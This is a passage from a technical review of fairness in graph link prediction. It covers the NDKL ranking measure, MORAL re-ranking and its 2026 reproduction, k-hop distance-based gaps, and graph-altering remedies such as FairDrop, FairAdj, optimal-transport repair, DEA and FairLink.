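$$\text{NDKL}=\frac1Z\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\,D_{KL}\big(\hat\pi_k\,\|\,\pi\big),\qquad Z=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{\log_2(k+1)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln(p_t/q_t)$ is zero if the mixes $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. NDKL is therefore a weighted average, over all places in the list, of how far the list's mix up to that place differs from the network's mix.

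Take a network where half of the links are within group A (AA), a quarter are within group B (BB) and a quarter are cross-group (AB). A model lists four links in the order AA, AA, AB, BB. After one place, the list is all AA, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.5)=0.69$. It is still 0.69 after two places. After three, the list is two-thirds AA and one-third AB, which gives

$$\tfrac23\ln\frac{2/3}{1/2}+\tfrac13\ln\frac{1/3}{1/4}=0.29.$$

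After four places, the list matches the network and the divergence is zero. The weights of the four places are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The weighted sum is 1.27 and the weights add up to 2.56, so NDKL is 0.50. Other orders of the same four links give different values:

| Order | NDKL |
|---|---|
| AA, BB, AB, AA | 0.37 |
| AA, AA, AB, BB | 0.50 |
| AB, BB, AA, AA | 0.72 |

If the four scores were almost equal, the parity gap would be close to zero for all three orders. Mattos and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison on six networks. They fixed the number of links of each type, assumed all the links were real and compared the best order they could construct with the worst. The parity gap and precision were the same for both orders, but NDKL differed greatly.

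They also state that NDKL lies between zero and $\ln(1/\pi_{\min})$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest type. No list can reach zero if there is more than one type, because the first place can hold only one link. The minimum in the example is 0.37. In a longer list, the first few places matter less and the minimum falls, so NDKL values for lists of different lengths are not comparable.

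NDKL also rises much more when a list has too many links of a rare type than when it has too few. In Credit, a network of borrowers with age as the sensitive attribute, 86% of links are within one age group, 12% are cross-group and 2% are within the other. A list containing only the most common type would have an NDKL of $\ln(1/0.86)$, or 0.15. Graphair, a method for learning fair representations, had an NDKL of 0.67 on this network, so its list must have included too many links of at least one rarer type. A high NDKL therefore doesn't mean that a minority got too little exposure.

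### Re-ranking with MORAL

Mattos and colleagues propose a method called MORAL to bring NDKL down. For two groups, it works as follows.

1. Divide the training links into AA, BB and AB, and train a separate link predictor on each type.
2. Let each predictor score the candidate pairs of its own type, and sort each type's candidates by score.
3. Set the target $\pi$ to the mix of links in the observed network.
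4. For the next place in the final list, consider the best remaining candidate of each type. Work out the mix that the list would have if that candidate were added, and choose the type that gives the smallest divergence from $\pi$.
5. Remove the chosen pair from its type's candidates and repeat until the list is full.

With the mix from the example, adding AA first gives a divergence of 0.69 and adding either other type gives 1.39, so the list starts with AA. Adding a second AA would leave the divergence at 0.69, while adding BB or AB would reduce it to 0.35. The rule breaks this tie by taking the type it checks first, here BB. It then adds AB and finally AA, which gives the best order in the table.

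The separate predictors also partly address the problem of mirror-image nodes. Each predictor is a GCN with the usual limits, but a pair's group labels determine which predictor scores it, so $v_1$–$v_2$ and $v_1$–$v_3$ can get different scores.

In the original tests, MORAL had the lowest NDKL on all six networks, between 0.01 and 0.04 for the top 1,000 pairs. Nine other methods scored between 0.03 and 0.80. The sensitive attributes were properties of people, such as gender, age and nationality.

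In an appendix, Mattos and colleagues add one test on Cora, with article category as the sensitive attribute. They trained one predictor per category to avoid training 28. MORAL's NDKL was 0.0471, and the three other methods had 0.0484, 0.0522 and 0.0540. The best of the three was within 3% of MORAL, which is weak evidence that re-ranking reduces exposure bias between article categories. MORAL was clearly more precise than that method, with true links making up 72% of its top 1,000 pairs, compared with 52%.

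### The reproduction of August 2026

Oldenburg and colleagues repeated the paper's main experiments and upheld its three claims: that the parity gap can hide differences between pair types, that NDKL detects them, and that MORAL reduces NDKL with little loss of precision. They also found that the released code differed from the paper in several ways.

- The code calculated the target mix from the groups of single nodes, not from pair types.
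- It calculated the parity gap from the group of only one end of each pair.
- The re-ranking step compared raw counts with the target instead of shares.
- The code for NDKL and for dividing the data was missing.
- For the two samples of Pokec, the text, tables and code disagreed about whether the sensitive attribute was gender or region.

The parity error weakens part of the original evidence. Mattos and colleagues reported parity gaps close to zero for many methods with very different NDKL values, and took this as a sign that the gap misses exposure bias. If those figures came from the released code, they don't measure the difference between within-group and cross-group pairs.

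The corrected experiments used three random seeds and the top 1,000 pairs. The methods compared with MORAL include FairWalk and DetConstSort. At each step of a random walk, FairWalk chooses the next node's group with equal probability, then chooses a node from that group. DetConstSort re-ranks a list so that each type has a minimum number of places above every cutoff in the list. The table shows the range over the six networks, except for FairAdj, whose range covers only three because it ran out of memory on the others.

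| Method | NDKL | AWRF | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 0.00–0.01 | 0.001–0.003 | 0.75–1.00 |
| DetConstSort | 0.01–0.03 | 0.011–0.123 | 0.75–1.00 |
| FairWalk | 0.02–0.03 | 0.011–0.084 | 0.53–1.00 |
| FairAdj | 0.01–0.04 | 0.016–0.081 | 0.52–0.99 |

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) adds up the weights of the ranking positions held by each pair type and compares the totals with the target mix. Oldenburg and colleagues included it because MORAL's rule minimises the same divergence that NDKL measures, so NDKL could favour MORAL.

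MORAL is still the best method by both measures, but its advantage in NDKL is far smaller than in the original paper. Some of the original comparisons were clearly faulty. On Facebook, for instance, DetConstSort's precision was 0.00 in the original and 0.97 in the reproduction. Low NDKL is also easier to achieve on the reproduction's test sets, because Oldenburg and colleagues sampled non-links with the same mix of pair types as the true links. Even a random ranking would therefore come close to the target.

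MORAL's own NDKL is weak evidence of how well its predictors work. The rule in step 4 uses the target and the places already filled to choose the type of pair for each place. Scores determine only which pair of that type goes there. Unless a type runs out of candidates, the sequence of types is the same whatever the predictors learn. This explains why the standard deviation of MORAL's NDKL is 0.0000 on all eight networks in the reproduction's ablation study. Applying the rule by hand to Facebook's mix of 44%, 42% and 14% gives about 0.008, and the measured value is 0.0084. Nearly four-fifths of this comes from the first place, because a single pair can't match a mix of types.

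The same re-ranking would therefore give the same NDKL with a single ordinary predictor. The ablation study is consistent with this. The separate predictors had an average NDKL of 0.0197 before re-ranking, about the level of the other methods, and 0.0065 after it. Oldenburg and colleagues leave open whether separate predictors are necessary, which matters because their number grows quickly with the number of groups.

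In a stress test across levels of homophily, Oldenburg and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with random features that carried no group information. They varied the minority's share of the nodes from 5% to 50% and varied each group's preference for its own members separately. MORAL's NDKL and AWRF peaked at an edge homophily of about 0.6, but the peak didn't follow homophily relative to chance. They attribute the peak to the many competing types of link at medium homophily. At high homophily, they argue, some types have few candidates, which leaves less room for the exposure to differ from the target.

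A simpler explanation for the peak at an edge homophily of about 0.6 is that the minimum NDKL is highest there. The first place in a ranking holds only one pair type, so it departs most from the target when no type dominates. The three pair types are equally common when edge homophily is 0.67. If the minority is so small that its internal links hardly count, the two remaining types are equally common at 0.50. The ranking rule alone would therefore produce a peak at about 0.6, which may not mean that real models are most biased there. Oldenburg and colleagues recommend starting audits at medium homophily, but a test with ordinary predictors is needed to support this.

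Small test sets are a simpler explanation for the low precision in these graphs, which the paper attributes to uninformative features. Each graph has about 6,000 links, so a 10% test set contains about 600, and at most 60% of 1,000 predicted links can be correct.

**Up to ten groups.** In the last trial, Oldenburg and colleagues divided the people in a version of Credit into as many as ten age groups. Ten groups gave 55 pair types, as many as in Amazon Computers. They built the network by linking each person to the ten people with the most similar features, so the links are not observed relationships. Precision and a related measure of ranking quality stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. NDKL and AWRF rose steadily with the number of pair types, while the parity gap remained around 0.0001.

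Some of the rise in NDKL is unavoidable, because a list needs at least 55 places before every type can appear. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise comes from how NDKL accumulates deviations. The flat parity gap is also less informative than it looks, because their version compares average scores only among the top 1,000 pairs, where a good model gives nearly every pair a high score. A list with 990 within-group links and 10 cross-group links could have a gap of zero. Comparing the share of all available within-group pairs that reach the list with the same share for cross-group pairs would show the difference.

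### Distance in the network

Pairs of the same type can also differ in distance, which is the smallest number of links on a path between the two nodes. In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey, Viard and Laclau argue that a model trained to close the parity gap will predict the most likely cross-group links, which are mostly in places where the groups already mix, so a segregated cluster elsewhere in the network gains no such links. They measure disparities separately at each distance $k$, much as LinkedIn labels its suggestions by distance.

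Their split of the parity gap by distance works as follows. If $d$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$, then

$$\Delta_{SP}=\Big|\sum_k\Big(\Pr(d=k\mid s_i=s_j)\,\mathbb E[g\mid s_i=s_j,d=k]-\Pr(d=k\mid s_i\neq s_j)\,\mathbb E[g\mid s_i\neq s_j,d=k]\Big)\Big|.$$

The published formula also splits each term by node, which shows that some nodes count more than others at a given distance. In the six-article graph, the parity gap of 0.21 divides as follows.

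| Distance | Within-group pairs | Cross-group pairs | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | +0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −0.07 |

Large contributions with opposite signs partly cancel. A contribution can be negative even when the model scores within-group pairs higher than cross-group pairs at that distance. At distance 2, the within-group pair scores 0.67 and the cross-group pairs average 0.44, but the contribution is negative only because most pairs at that distance are cross-group.

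Marey, Viard and Laclau therefore define a separate gap for each distance. Let $N_k(i)$ be the nodes at distance $k$ from node $i$, and $n_s^{(k)}$ the number of nodes in group $s$ that have any. The exposure of group $s$ to group $t$ is

$$\phi^{(k)}_{s\to t}=\frac1{n_s^{(k)}}\sum_{i\in s}\frac{1}{|N_k(i)|}\sum_{j\in N_k(i),\,s_j=t}g(i,j),$$

and the $k$-hop gap is the largest difference between any two groups in their exposure to the same group $t$. Every node counts equally, so a few well-connected nodes can't dominate the result. Replacing all scores $g(i,j)$ with 1 gives the structural bias of the graph, which depends only on who is at distance $k$ from whom. At distance 1, the six-article graph has a structural bias of 0.72 and a $k$-hop gap of 0.47.

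Two toy graphs show what this adds to assortativity. Each has a blue hub linked to a red hub. In the first graph, each hub is also linked to $n$ blue and $n$ red nodes. In the second, each hub is also linked to $n$ nodes of its own colour, each of which is linked to one further node of the other colour. The two graphs have the same numbers of within-group and cross-group links, and assortativity is close to zero in both if $n$ is large. As $n$ grows, the structural bias in the first graph tends to zero at every distance. In the second, it tends to ½ at distance 1 and to 1 at distance 3, where almost all the nodes a node can reach are of the opposite colour.

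The experiments cover four real networks and one generated graph, with averages over ten random splits. The results for Citeseer are below.

| Model | Gap at distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Node2vec | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| CrossWalk, FairMILE and UGE | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.49–0.52 |
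| Node2vec, corrected at distance 2 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

The GCN has a parity gap of only 5 points but large gaps at each distance. CrossWalk, FairMILE and UGE, three methods designed for fairness, have no parity gap but still have gaps by distance of 0.22 to 0.30. Marey, Viard and Laclau conclude that existing methods don't address bias at specific distances.

The measure accounts for much of this result. If a model gives every pair the same score $c$, its $k$-hop gap is $c$ times the structural bias, even though it treats all groups alike. The three fairness methods seem to have done almost exactly that, since their accuracy is at chance level and their gaps are the same to two decimal places at all six distances measured. A $k$-hop gap of 0.30 may therefore reflect only the composition of the network. The paper also reports that a model's gaps tend to be largest at the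 distances with the most structural bias, but a constant score would produce the same pattern. Comparing each model with a constant score equal to the model's average would show how much bias the model adds.

Marey, Viard and Laclau also correct predictions by adjusting the scores of node pairs at a chosen distance, with a penalty for large changes. At distance 1, the correction did not reduce accuracy on any network, but these pairs are already linked in the training data, so changing their scores does not affect new suggestions. Distance 2 matters more because many future links join nodes with a shared neighbour.

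At that distance, the results depended on the model and the network. On Citeseer, the correction reduced Node2vec's gap from 0.39 to 0.06, while its AUC fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. The GCN's AUC on the same network fell from 0.63 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. On a network of political blogs, the GCN's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.61 and its equal-opportunity gap rose from 0.09 to 0.40.

The correction doesn't alter scores at other distances, but changing the graph does. Adding links to the blog network to reduce structural bias at distance 2 also reduced it at distance 1 but increased it at distance 3.

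### Preserving the mix or equalising it

In a homophilous network, a model can't have both a low NDKL and a low parity gap. A low NDKL requires a list to have the same mix of pair types as the observed network, while a low parity gap requires the average score to be the same for each pair type, however often pairs of that type are linked.

NDKL and the parity gap conflict on Cora. A perfect predictor that lists true links in random order fills about 81% of the places with within-category links, as in the network, so its NDKL is close to the minimum. Yet its parity gap in a balanced test is 63 points. A long list in which categories mix by chance, with about 18% within-category links, treats the two classes of pairs equally, but its NDKL is at least 0.9. A list with no cross-category links would have a much better NDKL, about 0.2 if its within-category links were in the right proportions.

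Mattos and colleagues prefer to preserve the mix because they are concerned about distortions that a model adds. If a model repeatedly gives one pair type more exposure than its share of links, the network it helps build will drift further toward that type. Preserving the mix also sacrifices little accuracy, since a perfect ranking already does so. Equalising it can reduce accuracy substantially. A 10% test set from Cora has about 530 links, of which 100 are cross-category. A list of 500 pairs with the observed mix could consist entirely of true links. With the chance mix, the list would need 410 cross-category pairs, so at most 190 of the 500 pairs could be true links. Some of the other 310 might still be useful suggestions.

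The case for equalising is that a network's present links are a poor standard of fairness if exclusion or prejudice helped to create them. A model can also deepen the separation that worries Li and colleagues even if it doesn't exaggerate the existing pattern. Navarro and colleagues likewise want links that don't depend on group membership, arguing that real data can carry historical biases into whatever researchers build from them.

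Oldenburg and colleagues recommend NDKL but acknowledge this limit. They call preserving the mix "a non-amplification objective, not a corrective one". If the observed mix reflects historical bias, a low NDKL shows only that the list reproduces that mix. In Credit, for example, a list with a perfect score would give links within the smaller age group 2% of the places, whatever the reason for their rarity.

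Preserving the observed mix is easier to defend for article categories, where much of the homophily reflects relevance, than for groups of people. The target mix $\pi$ can also be set to something else. Setting it to each type's share of all possible pairs would make NDKL a rank-aware test of parity across all pair types. MORAL could aim for that mix or for one between it and the observed mix. Someone would still have to choose how far to move from the observed mix, because neither NDKL nor the parity gap determines that.

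## Remedies that change the graph

If a homophilous network leads a model to favour within-group pairs, one remedy is to change the links it learns from. Researchers developed the main methods for doing this between 2020 and 2024, and newer papers mostly cite them as earlier work or use them as baselines. On citation networks, the simplest method, FairDrop, barely changed the parity gap of a GCN. FairAdj and optimal-transport repair reduced the gap more, but usually lowered accuracy substantially. Two later methods had better results, although it is unclear how much of their improvement came from changing the graph.

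### FairDrop: dropping links with a bias

Spinelli and colleagues proposed FairDrop in 2021. Before each pass over the training data, it makes a new random copy of the graph with fewer within-group links, in three steps:

1. Build a mask with an entry $m_{ij}$ for each pair of nodes, equal to 1 if they are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group.
2. Flip some entries at random. Each entry keeps its value with probability $\frac12+\delta$ and switches with probability $\frac12-\delta$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and ½.
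3. Keep a link if its mask entry is now 1, and drop it otherwise.

Step 2 is randomised response, a technique from survey research. People asked a sensitive yes-or-no question toss a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random, so no single answer reveals the truth about them. FairDrop uses the same mechanism, with $\delta$ controlling how strongly it favours cross-group links. A cross-group link survives with probability $\frac12+\delta$ and a within-group link with probability $\frac12-\delta$. At $\delta=0$, FairDrop is ordinary edge dropout and removes half of all links. At $\delta=\frac12$, it removes every within-group link and keeps every cross-group link.

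In Cora, about 810 of every 1,000 links are within-category. At $\delta=0.25$, the value in the main experiments, about $0.25\times810\approx203$ within-category links and $0.75\times190\approx143$ cross-category links remain, so edge homophily falls from 81% to 59%.

This is still far above the 17% or so expected by chance. Getting close to that level would require a $\delta$ of about 0.45, which would leave only about 40 of the 810 within-category links. Category also remains strong evidence of a link at $\delta=0.25$. In Cora, the odds of a link are about 19 times higher for a within-category pair than for a cross-category pair, and thinning only reduces this to about six times.

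### FairAdj: new weights for existing links

FairAdj, which Li and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the list of links but changes their weights. Instead of the equal weights of plain averaging, it learns weights that bring the average scores of within-group and cross-group pairs closer together. Its base model is a variational graph autoencoder, and training alternates between two tasks:

1. For $T_1$ steps, hold the link weights fixed and train the neural network to predict links.
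2. For $T_2$ steps, hold the neural network fixed and adjust the link weights to reduce the raw parity gap over all pairs of nodes.

Pairs without a link must keep a weight of zero, because invented links could mislead the model. The weights in each neighbourhood must also be non-negative and sum to 1. Li and colleagues found that training became numerically unstable without any constraints.

After each adjustment, FairAdj moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the second constraint. Suppose an article averages over itself and three neighbours, each with weight 0.25, and an adjustment changes the weights to −0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.70. FairAdj sets the negative weight to zero and subtracts 0.067 from each of the others, which gives 0, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.63. A neighbour with zero weight no longer affects the average, so FairAdj can effectively remove a link too.

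The first constraint limits what FairAdj can do in a sparse network. Cora has 1,003 cross-category links, so at most 2,006 of its 2,708 articles can have one. For at least a quarter of the articles, a single layer cannot bring in features from another category, whatever the weights. A second layer helps only if a neighbour has a cross-category link.

Li and colleagues tested their method on three social networks and three citation networks. On UNC28, a friendship network of 4,018 students and staff at one university, gender was the sensitive attribute. With $T_2=5$, the parity gap fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points and the AUC from 87.6% to 87.0%. Increasing $T_2$ to 20 brought no further improvement. The gap was small to begin with, so this is a weak test of the method.

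On Citeseer, FairAdj put more cross-category links among the highest-scoring pairs but found fewer of the true links. The FairAdj paper seems to use an unusual version of Citeseer. It reports 2,089 within-category and 2,571 cross-category links, which gives an edge homophily of 45% instead of the usual 74%.

**Memory use.** At each fairness step, FairAdj calculates a score for every pair of nodes, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. At four bytes per score, one table of scores takes 29 megabytes for Cora, 0.76 gigabytes for Amazon Computers and about 14 gigabytes for a network of 60,000 nodes. Training needs several tables of this size at once, which is probably why FairAdj ran out of memory on three of six networks in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* and again in the 2026 reproduction by Oldenburg and colleagues, who used A100 data-centre GPUs.

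The fairness step can calculate the raw parity gap from one average representation per group, so it doesn't need the full table. A version of FairAdj that did this, and sampled pairs for the prediction step, should work on much larger networks.

### A comparison on three citation networks

Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane (2023), in *Drop Edges and Adapt*, proposed a method called DEA that learns which links to drop. It starts from a GNN that is already trained. A small additional network takes the representations at the two ends of each link, computes a score, adds random noise and keeps the link if the result is high enough. DEA then trains both networks for another 100 passes, with a penalty for unequal predictions:

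$$\left|\frac1{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(e_{ij}-\bar e)\,\hat y_{ij}\right|.$$

Here $\hat y_{ij}$ is the predicted probability, $e_{ij}$ is 1 for a within-group link and 0 for a cross-group link, and $\bar e$ is the average of $e_{ij}$. The penalty equals $\bar e(1-\bar e)$ times the difference between the average scores of within-group and cross-group links. As the formula is written, the sum covers only true links, so the penalty directly penalises the equal-opportunity gap and reduces the parity gap only indirectly. DEA removed about 10% of the links, far fewer than FairDrop.

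The two papers led by Spinelli tested FairDrop, FairAdj and DEA on the same citation networks, using ten random splits with 80% of the links for training and 20% for testing. Each cell below gives the parity gap in points, followed by the AUC in percent.

| Method | Cora variant | Citeseer, reduced | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GCN | 53.5; 88.0 | 42.6; 86.7 | 43.9; 94.5 |
| GCN, unbiased dropout | 56.4; 90.1 | 44.9; 88.0 | 43.7; 94.6 |
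| GCN, FairDrop | 52.9; 90.1 | 42.6; 88.4 | 42.5; 94.8 |
| FairAdj, $T_2=5$ | 40.7; 83.0 | 39.2; 86.7 | 32.3; 84.1 |
| FairAdj, $T_2=20$ | 32.3; 79.0 | 31.0; 82.5 | 28.9; 82.1 |
| GCN, DEA | 35.0; 89.4 | 25.3; 88.2 | 45.0; 95.6 |

Spinelli and colleagues (2021) conclude that FairDrop improved the fairness measures on every dataset. However, the GCN's parity gap fell by only 0.6 points on Cora, not at all on Citeseer and by 1.4 points on PubMed. Comparing FairDrop with unbiased dropout isolates the effect of the bias, and there the reductions were 3.5, 2.3 and 1.2 points respectively. The higher AUC on Cora comes from dropout in general, since unbiased dropout improved it just as much.

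FairDrop reduced the gap more with the graph attention network on Cora, from 54.9 to 48.9 points, but on Citeseer it rose slightly. FairDrop also reduced equalized-odds gaps, for example from 34.8 to 31.0 points for the GCN on Cora. A stronger bias would presumably reduce the gaps further. In a separate test on Citeseer, accuracy held up for $\delta$ between 0.2 and 0.3 but dropped sharply above a certain value.

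FairDrop's main advantage is speed. Training on Cora took 2 seconds, compared with 16 to 41 seconds for FairAdj.

FairAdj reduced the parity gap on all three networks, but at the stronger setting the AUC fell by 9 points on Cora and 12 on PubMed. The comparison has no untreated autoencoder, so part of the difference may come from FairAdj's base model. Liu and colleagues did include one in their tests on PubMed, where FairAdj reduced the gap by a similar proportion, from about 20.8 to 14.7 points, with an AUC of 90.5%.

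On DBLP, the network of computer scientists, FairAdj's parity gap was 11 points and the untreated GCN's was 38. But FairAdj's AUC was only 57%, compared with the GCN's 86%, so its small gap means little.

DEA had the best combination of gap and accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, but on PubMed it didn't reduce the parity gap. Its success on Cora and Citeseer is also somewhat uncertain, because Spinelli and colleagues (2023) used a different threshold for each method, between 0.4 and 0.7, to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, and the choice of threshold alone can change the gap.

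### Optimal transport: matching nodes across groups

FairDrop and FairAdj change links without comparing particular nodes. In *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020) instead match each node with nodes in the other group that have similar links, then give matched nodes the same links. They find the matches with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Here the distributions are the two groups, each node's position is its row of the adjacency matrix, and the movement between two nodes is the squared distance between their rows. For rows of zeros and ones, this is the number of nodes linked to only one of the pair.

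In the six-article graph, article 1 is linked to 2 and 3, and article 4 is linked to 3 and 5. Their rows differ in two places, so the distance between them is 2. Two ways of pairing articles across the categories give the smallest total distance, which is 8. One of them pairs 1 with 4, 2 with 6 and 3 with 5. The repair then replaces both rows in each pair with their average, so articles 1 and 4 both end up with a full link to article 3 and half-weight links to articles 2 and 5.

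After this repair, half of the link weight is within-group, compared with 83% before. Ignoring self-links, any one-to-one matching of two equally large groups gives the same share, because matched nodes have identical rows and a link that is within-group for one is cross-group for the other. If the groups differ in size, a node can have several partial matches. With more than two groups, the method moves all of them towards a common average distribution.

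Full repair discards much of the information specific to each node, so Laclau and colleagues offer a milder version with an extra term that keeps similar nodes of the same group similar. They tested both versions on three networks of people or blogs. The table shows results for full repair followed by Node2vec. The last column is the rate of predicted links among cross-group pairs divided by the rate among within-group pairs, so 1 means parity.

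| Network | Attribute | Assortativity | AUC | Cross-group rate ÷ within-group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | left or right | 0.81 → 0.14 | 0.75 → 0.66 | 0.10 → 0.54 |
| Facebook | gender | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| DBLP | continent | 0.83 → about 0 | 0.98 → 0.78 | 0.14 → 1.26 |

On DBLP, the repair overcorrected, and the model predicted links between continents more often than links within them. Laclau and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy there to unequal group sizes. The milder version kept more accuracy on the political blogs, with an AUC of 0.73, but the ratio reached only 0.25. Matching was clearly better than adding cross-group links at random, which reduced the AUC on the blogs to 0.53.

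The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than these results. Laclau and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the ratio for pairs is no higher than a similar ratio for single nodes, so a large disparity between nodes implies a large disparity between pairs. But removing the disparity between nodes only removes this upper limit, and the ratio for pairs could stay low.

*Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport* gives a sounder sufficient condition for dyadic fairness, which is that node representations have the same distribution in both groups. The paper's method, DyadicOT, extends the repair to attributed graphs by matching nodes on their features as well as their links, and averaging both. The experiments used Cora and Citeseer, with article category as the sensitive attribute and five random seeds.

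| Network and method | Accuracy | Cross-category rate ÷ within-category rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, untreated | 0.829 | 0.27 |
| Cora, links only (Laclau and colleagues) | 0.663 | 0.39 |
| Cora, DyadicOT | 0.614 | 0.84 |
| Citeseer, untreated | 0.820 | 0.37 |
| Citeseer, links only (Laclau and colleagues) | 0.821 | 0.39 |
| Citeseer, DyadicOT | 0.585 | 0.65 |

DyadicOT greatly reduced accuracy on Cora, though the paper describes the loss as tolerable. If half of the test pairs had a link, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and DyadicOT would have removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on Cora and almost three-quarters on Citeseer.

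The experiments also provide little evidence for repairing features, DyadicOT's main innovation. They used Node2vec, which ignores node features, so features could influence the results only through the matching. A GNN would have been a better test.

### FairLink: a replacement graph

Liu and colleagues developed FairLink in 2024 to handle fairness separately from training the final model. It learns a new graph with the same number of nodes as the original. Anyone could then train an ordinary link predictor on the new graph without adding a fairness penalty.

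To keep the new graph useful, FairLink makes it affect training in the same way as the original. A neural network learns by repeatedly moving its weights in the direction given by a gradient, which it calculates from the data. If two graphs produce the same gradient at every step, a network that starts from the same weights will follow the same path on both. FairLink works as follows:

1. Create a graph with random links. A small neural network generates the links from the node features, so FairLink doesn't have to learn a separate value for every pair.
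2. Run the same link predictor on the original graph and the new one, and calculate the gradient for each.
3. Change the features and the link generator in turn to reduce the distance between the two gradients, plus a penalty proportional to the parity gap.
4. Repeat throughout the predictor's training, so that the gradients match along the whole path.

The distance combines the angle between the gradients with the ordinary distance between them, because two gradients can point in the same direction but differ in length.

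The next table compares FairLink with an untreated variational autoencoder over ten runs. The F1 score combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links found.

| Network | Attribute | Parity gap, untreated → FairLink | Share of F1 score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | topic | about 20.8 → 5.4 | 97.1% |
| DBLP | continent | 7.4 → 1.3 | 99.3% |
| Google+ | gender | about 6.4 → 1.4 | 96.6% |
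| Facebook | gender | 2.0 → 0.8 | 99.95% |

On PubMed, FairLink's AUC was 95.2%, the second highest of eight methods. It reduced the gap there much more than FairAdj did, with less loss of accuracy. But FairLink also used a different GNN, GraphSAGE, and the main results include no GraphSAGE model trained on the original graph, so they can't separate the effect of the new graph from that of the GNN. Liu and colleagues partly address this by training other models, including the autoencoder, on the new graphs. They report smaller gaps in most combinations of model and network, which suggests that the new graphs did help.

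FairLink's two aims also conflict. If the gradients matched perfectly, training on the new graph would produce the same predictor as training on the original, and that predictor would have the same parity gap when applied to the original graph. Any reduction in the gap must therefore come from an imperfect match or from applying the predictor to the new graph. Liu and colleagues don't state which graph they use at test time.

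### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*FairProp*, a paper from October 2026, lists FairDrop and FairAdj in its literature review as earlier work on link prediction. FairAdj still appears in experiments, including those on generated graphs by Marey and colleagues. In their reproduction, Oldenburg and colleagues found it far more precise than *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* had reported. On Facebook, 94% of its top 1,000 pairs were true links, compared with 42% in the original, and on the network of German bank clients the figures were 99% and 54%. Differences in code, settings and test data can therefore affect FairAdj's apparent loss of precision more than the method itself does. Both studies tested FairAdj on networks of people, so they don't show how much precision it loses on citation or co-purchase networks.

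*FAROS* (2025) goes further than altering individual links. It uses a diffusion model to generate an artificial network and switches the sensitive attributes of some nodes during generation. Across different generators and settings, link predictors on the Cora citation network had AUCs of 83% to 90% and parity gaps of 10 to 15 points. Kose and Shen had found an AUC of 87% and a gap of 36 points with unmodified copies from GraphMaker, one of those generators. The improvement looks substantial, but the gaps in the *FAROS* experiments had standard deviations of 5 to 9 points.

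### What removing true links costs

A within-category citation usually correctly shows that one article drew on another. Removing it discards evidence about which articles are related, even if it also makes the network less homophilous. How much this matters depends on whether the removal is permanent.

FairDrop chooses a new set of links to remove before each pass. At $\delta=0.25$, an article with four within-category links and no others loses all of them in about 32% of passes. But each of these links is present in about 50 of the 200 passes, so the model still learns from all of them. This may be why FairDrop reduced the GCN's accuracy only slightly and why it barely changed the gap.

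*Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport* tested a much stronger version of FairDrop, which reduced Cora's assortativity from 0.77 to about −0.09. This implies a $\delta$ of about 0.48, which removes all but 2% or 3% of within-category links. At $\delta=0.25$, assortativity would still be about 0.5. Accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.533 in the experiment, close to guessing. The result is a poor guide to FairDrop at its usual setting, but it suggests that a model can't predict citations well if it sees almost none within a category.

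The other methods lose information in different ways. FairAdj can give a true link a weight of zero in every later prediction. Optimal-transport repair keeps true links at reduced weight but mixes them with links that never existed. In a citation network, it links an article to the references of its match in another field, as if the article had cited them.

### Whether the gain holds on the original graph

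A model that has learned to treat groups more equally should still show a smaller gap when given the original links. If the gap returns, the improvement depends on the altered graph, which someone would have to keep updating as new articles and citations appear.

Most of the experiments don't separate these cases. FairAdj calculates its final scores with the learned weights, and Li and colleagues report no results for the trained network with the original weights. FairDrop alters the graph only during training, so its small improvements probably apply to the original links.

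The clearest evidence comes from DEA, which Spinelli and colleagues tested on Citeseer with and without each of its two components. All four versions had an AUC of about 88%.

| Version of DEA | Parity gap |
|---|---|
| Extra training only | 45.2 ± 2.1 |
| Learned dropping, no penalty | 29.3 ± 0.6 |
| Penalty, no dropping | 30.9 ± 1.9 |
| Learned dropping and penalty | 25.3 ± 0.5 |

It is surprising that dropping links without a penalty worked, because nothing in that version rewards equal treatment of categories. The choice of thresholds may have contributed. The version with only the penalty changes the training objective and leaves every link in place, yet it achieved over 70% of the full reduction for this model and network.

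## Remedies that change the training objective

Several methods leave the graph unchanged and alter only the training objective, as DEA does when run with its penalty alone. The model usually fits the training links less well as a result. The main test on article and product categories is Kose and Shen's, in which the FairWire penalty cut the parity gap by more than four-fifths on Cora but only by a quarter on Amazon Photo. A later experiment also found that the penalty narrows the gap, but with a much larger loss of accuracy.

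### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the node representations. The link predictor learns to find links and to make the adversary fail. If $\mathcal L_{\text{link}}$ is the error in predicting links and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ the adversary's error, the link predictor typically minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{link}}-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},$$

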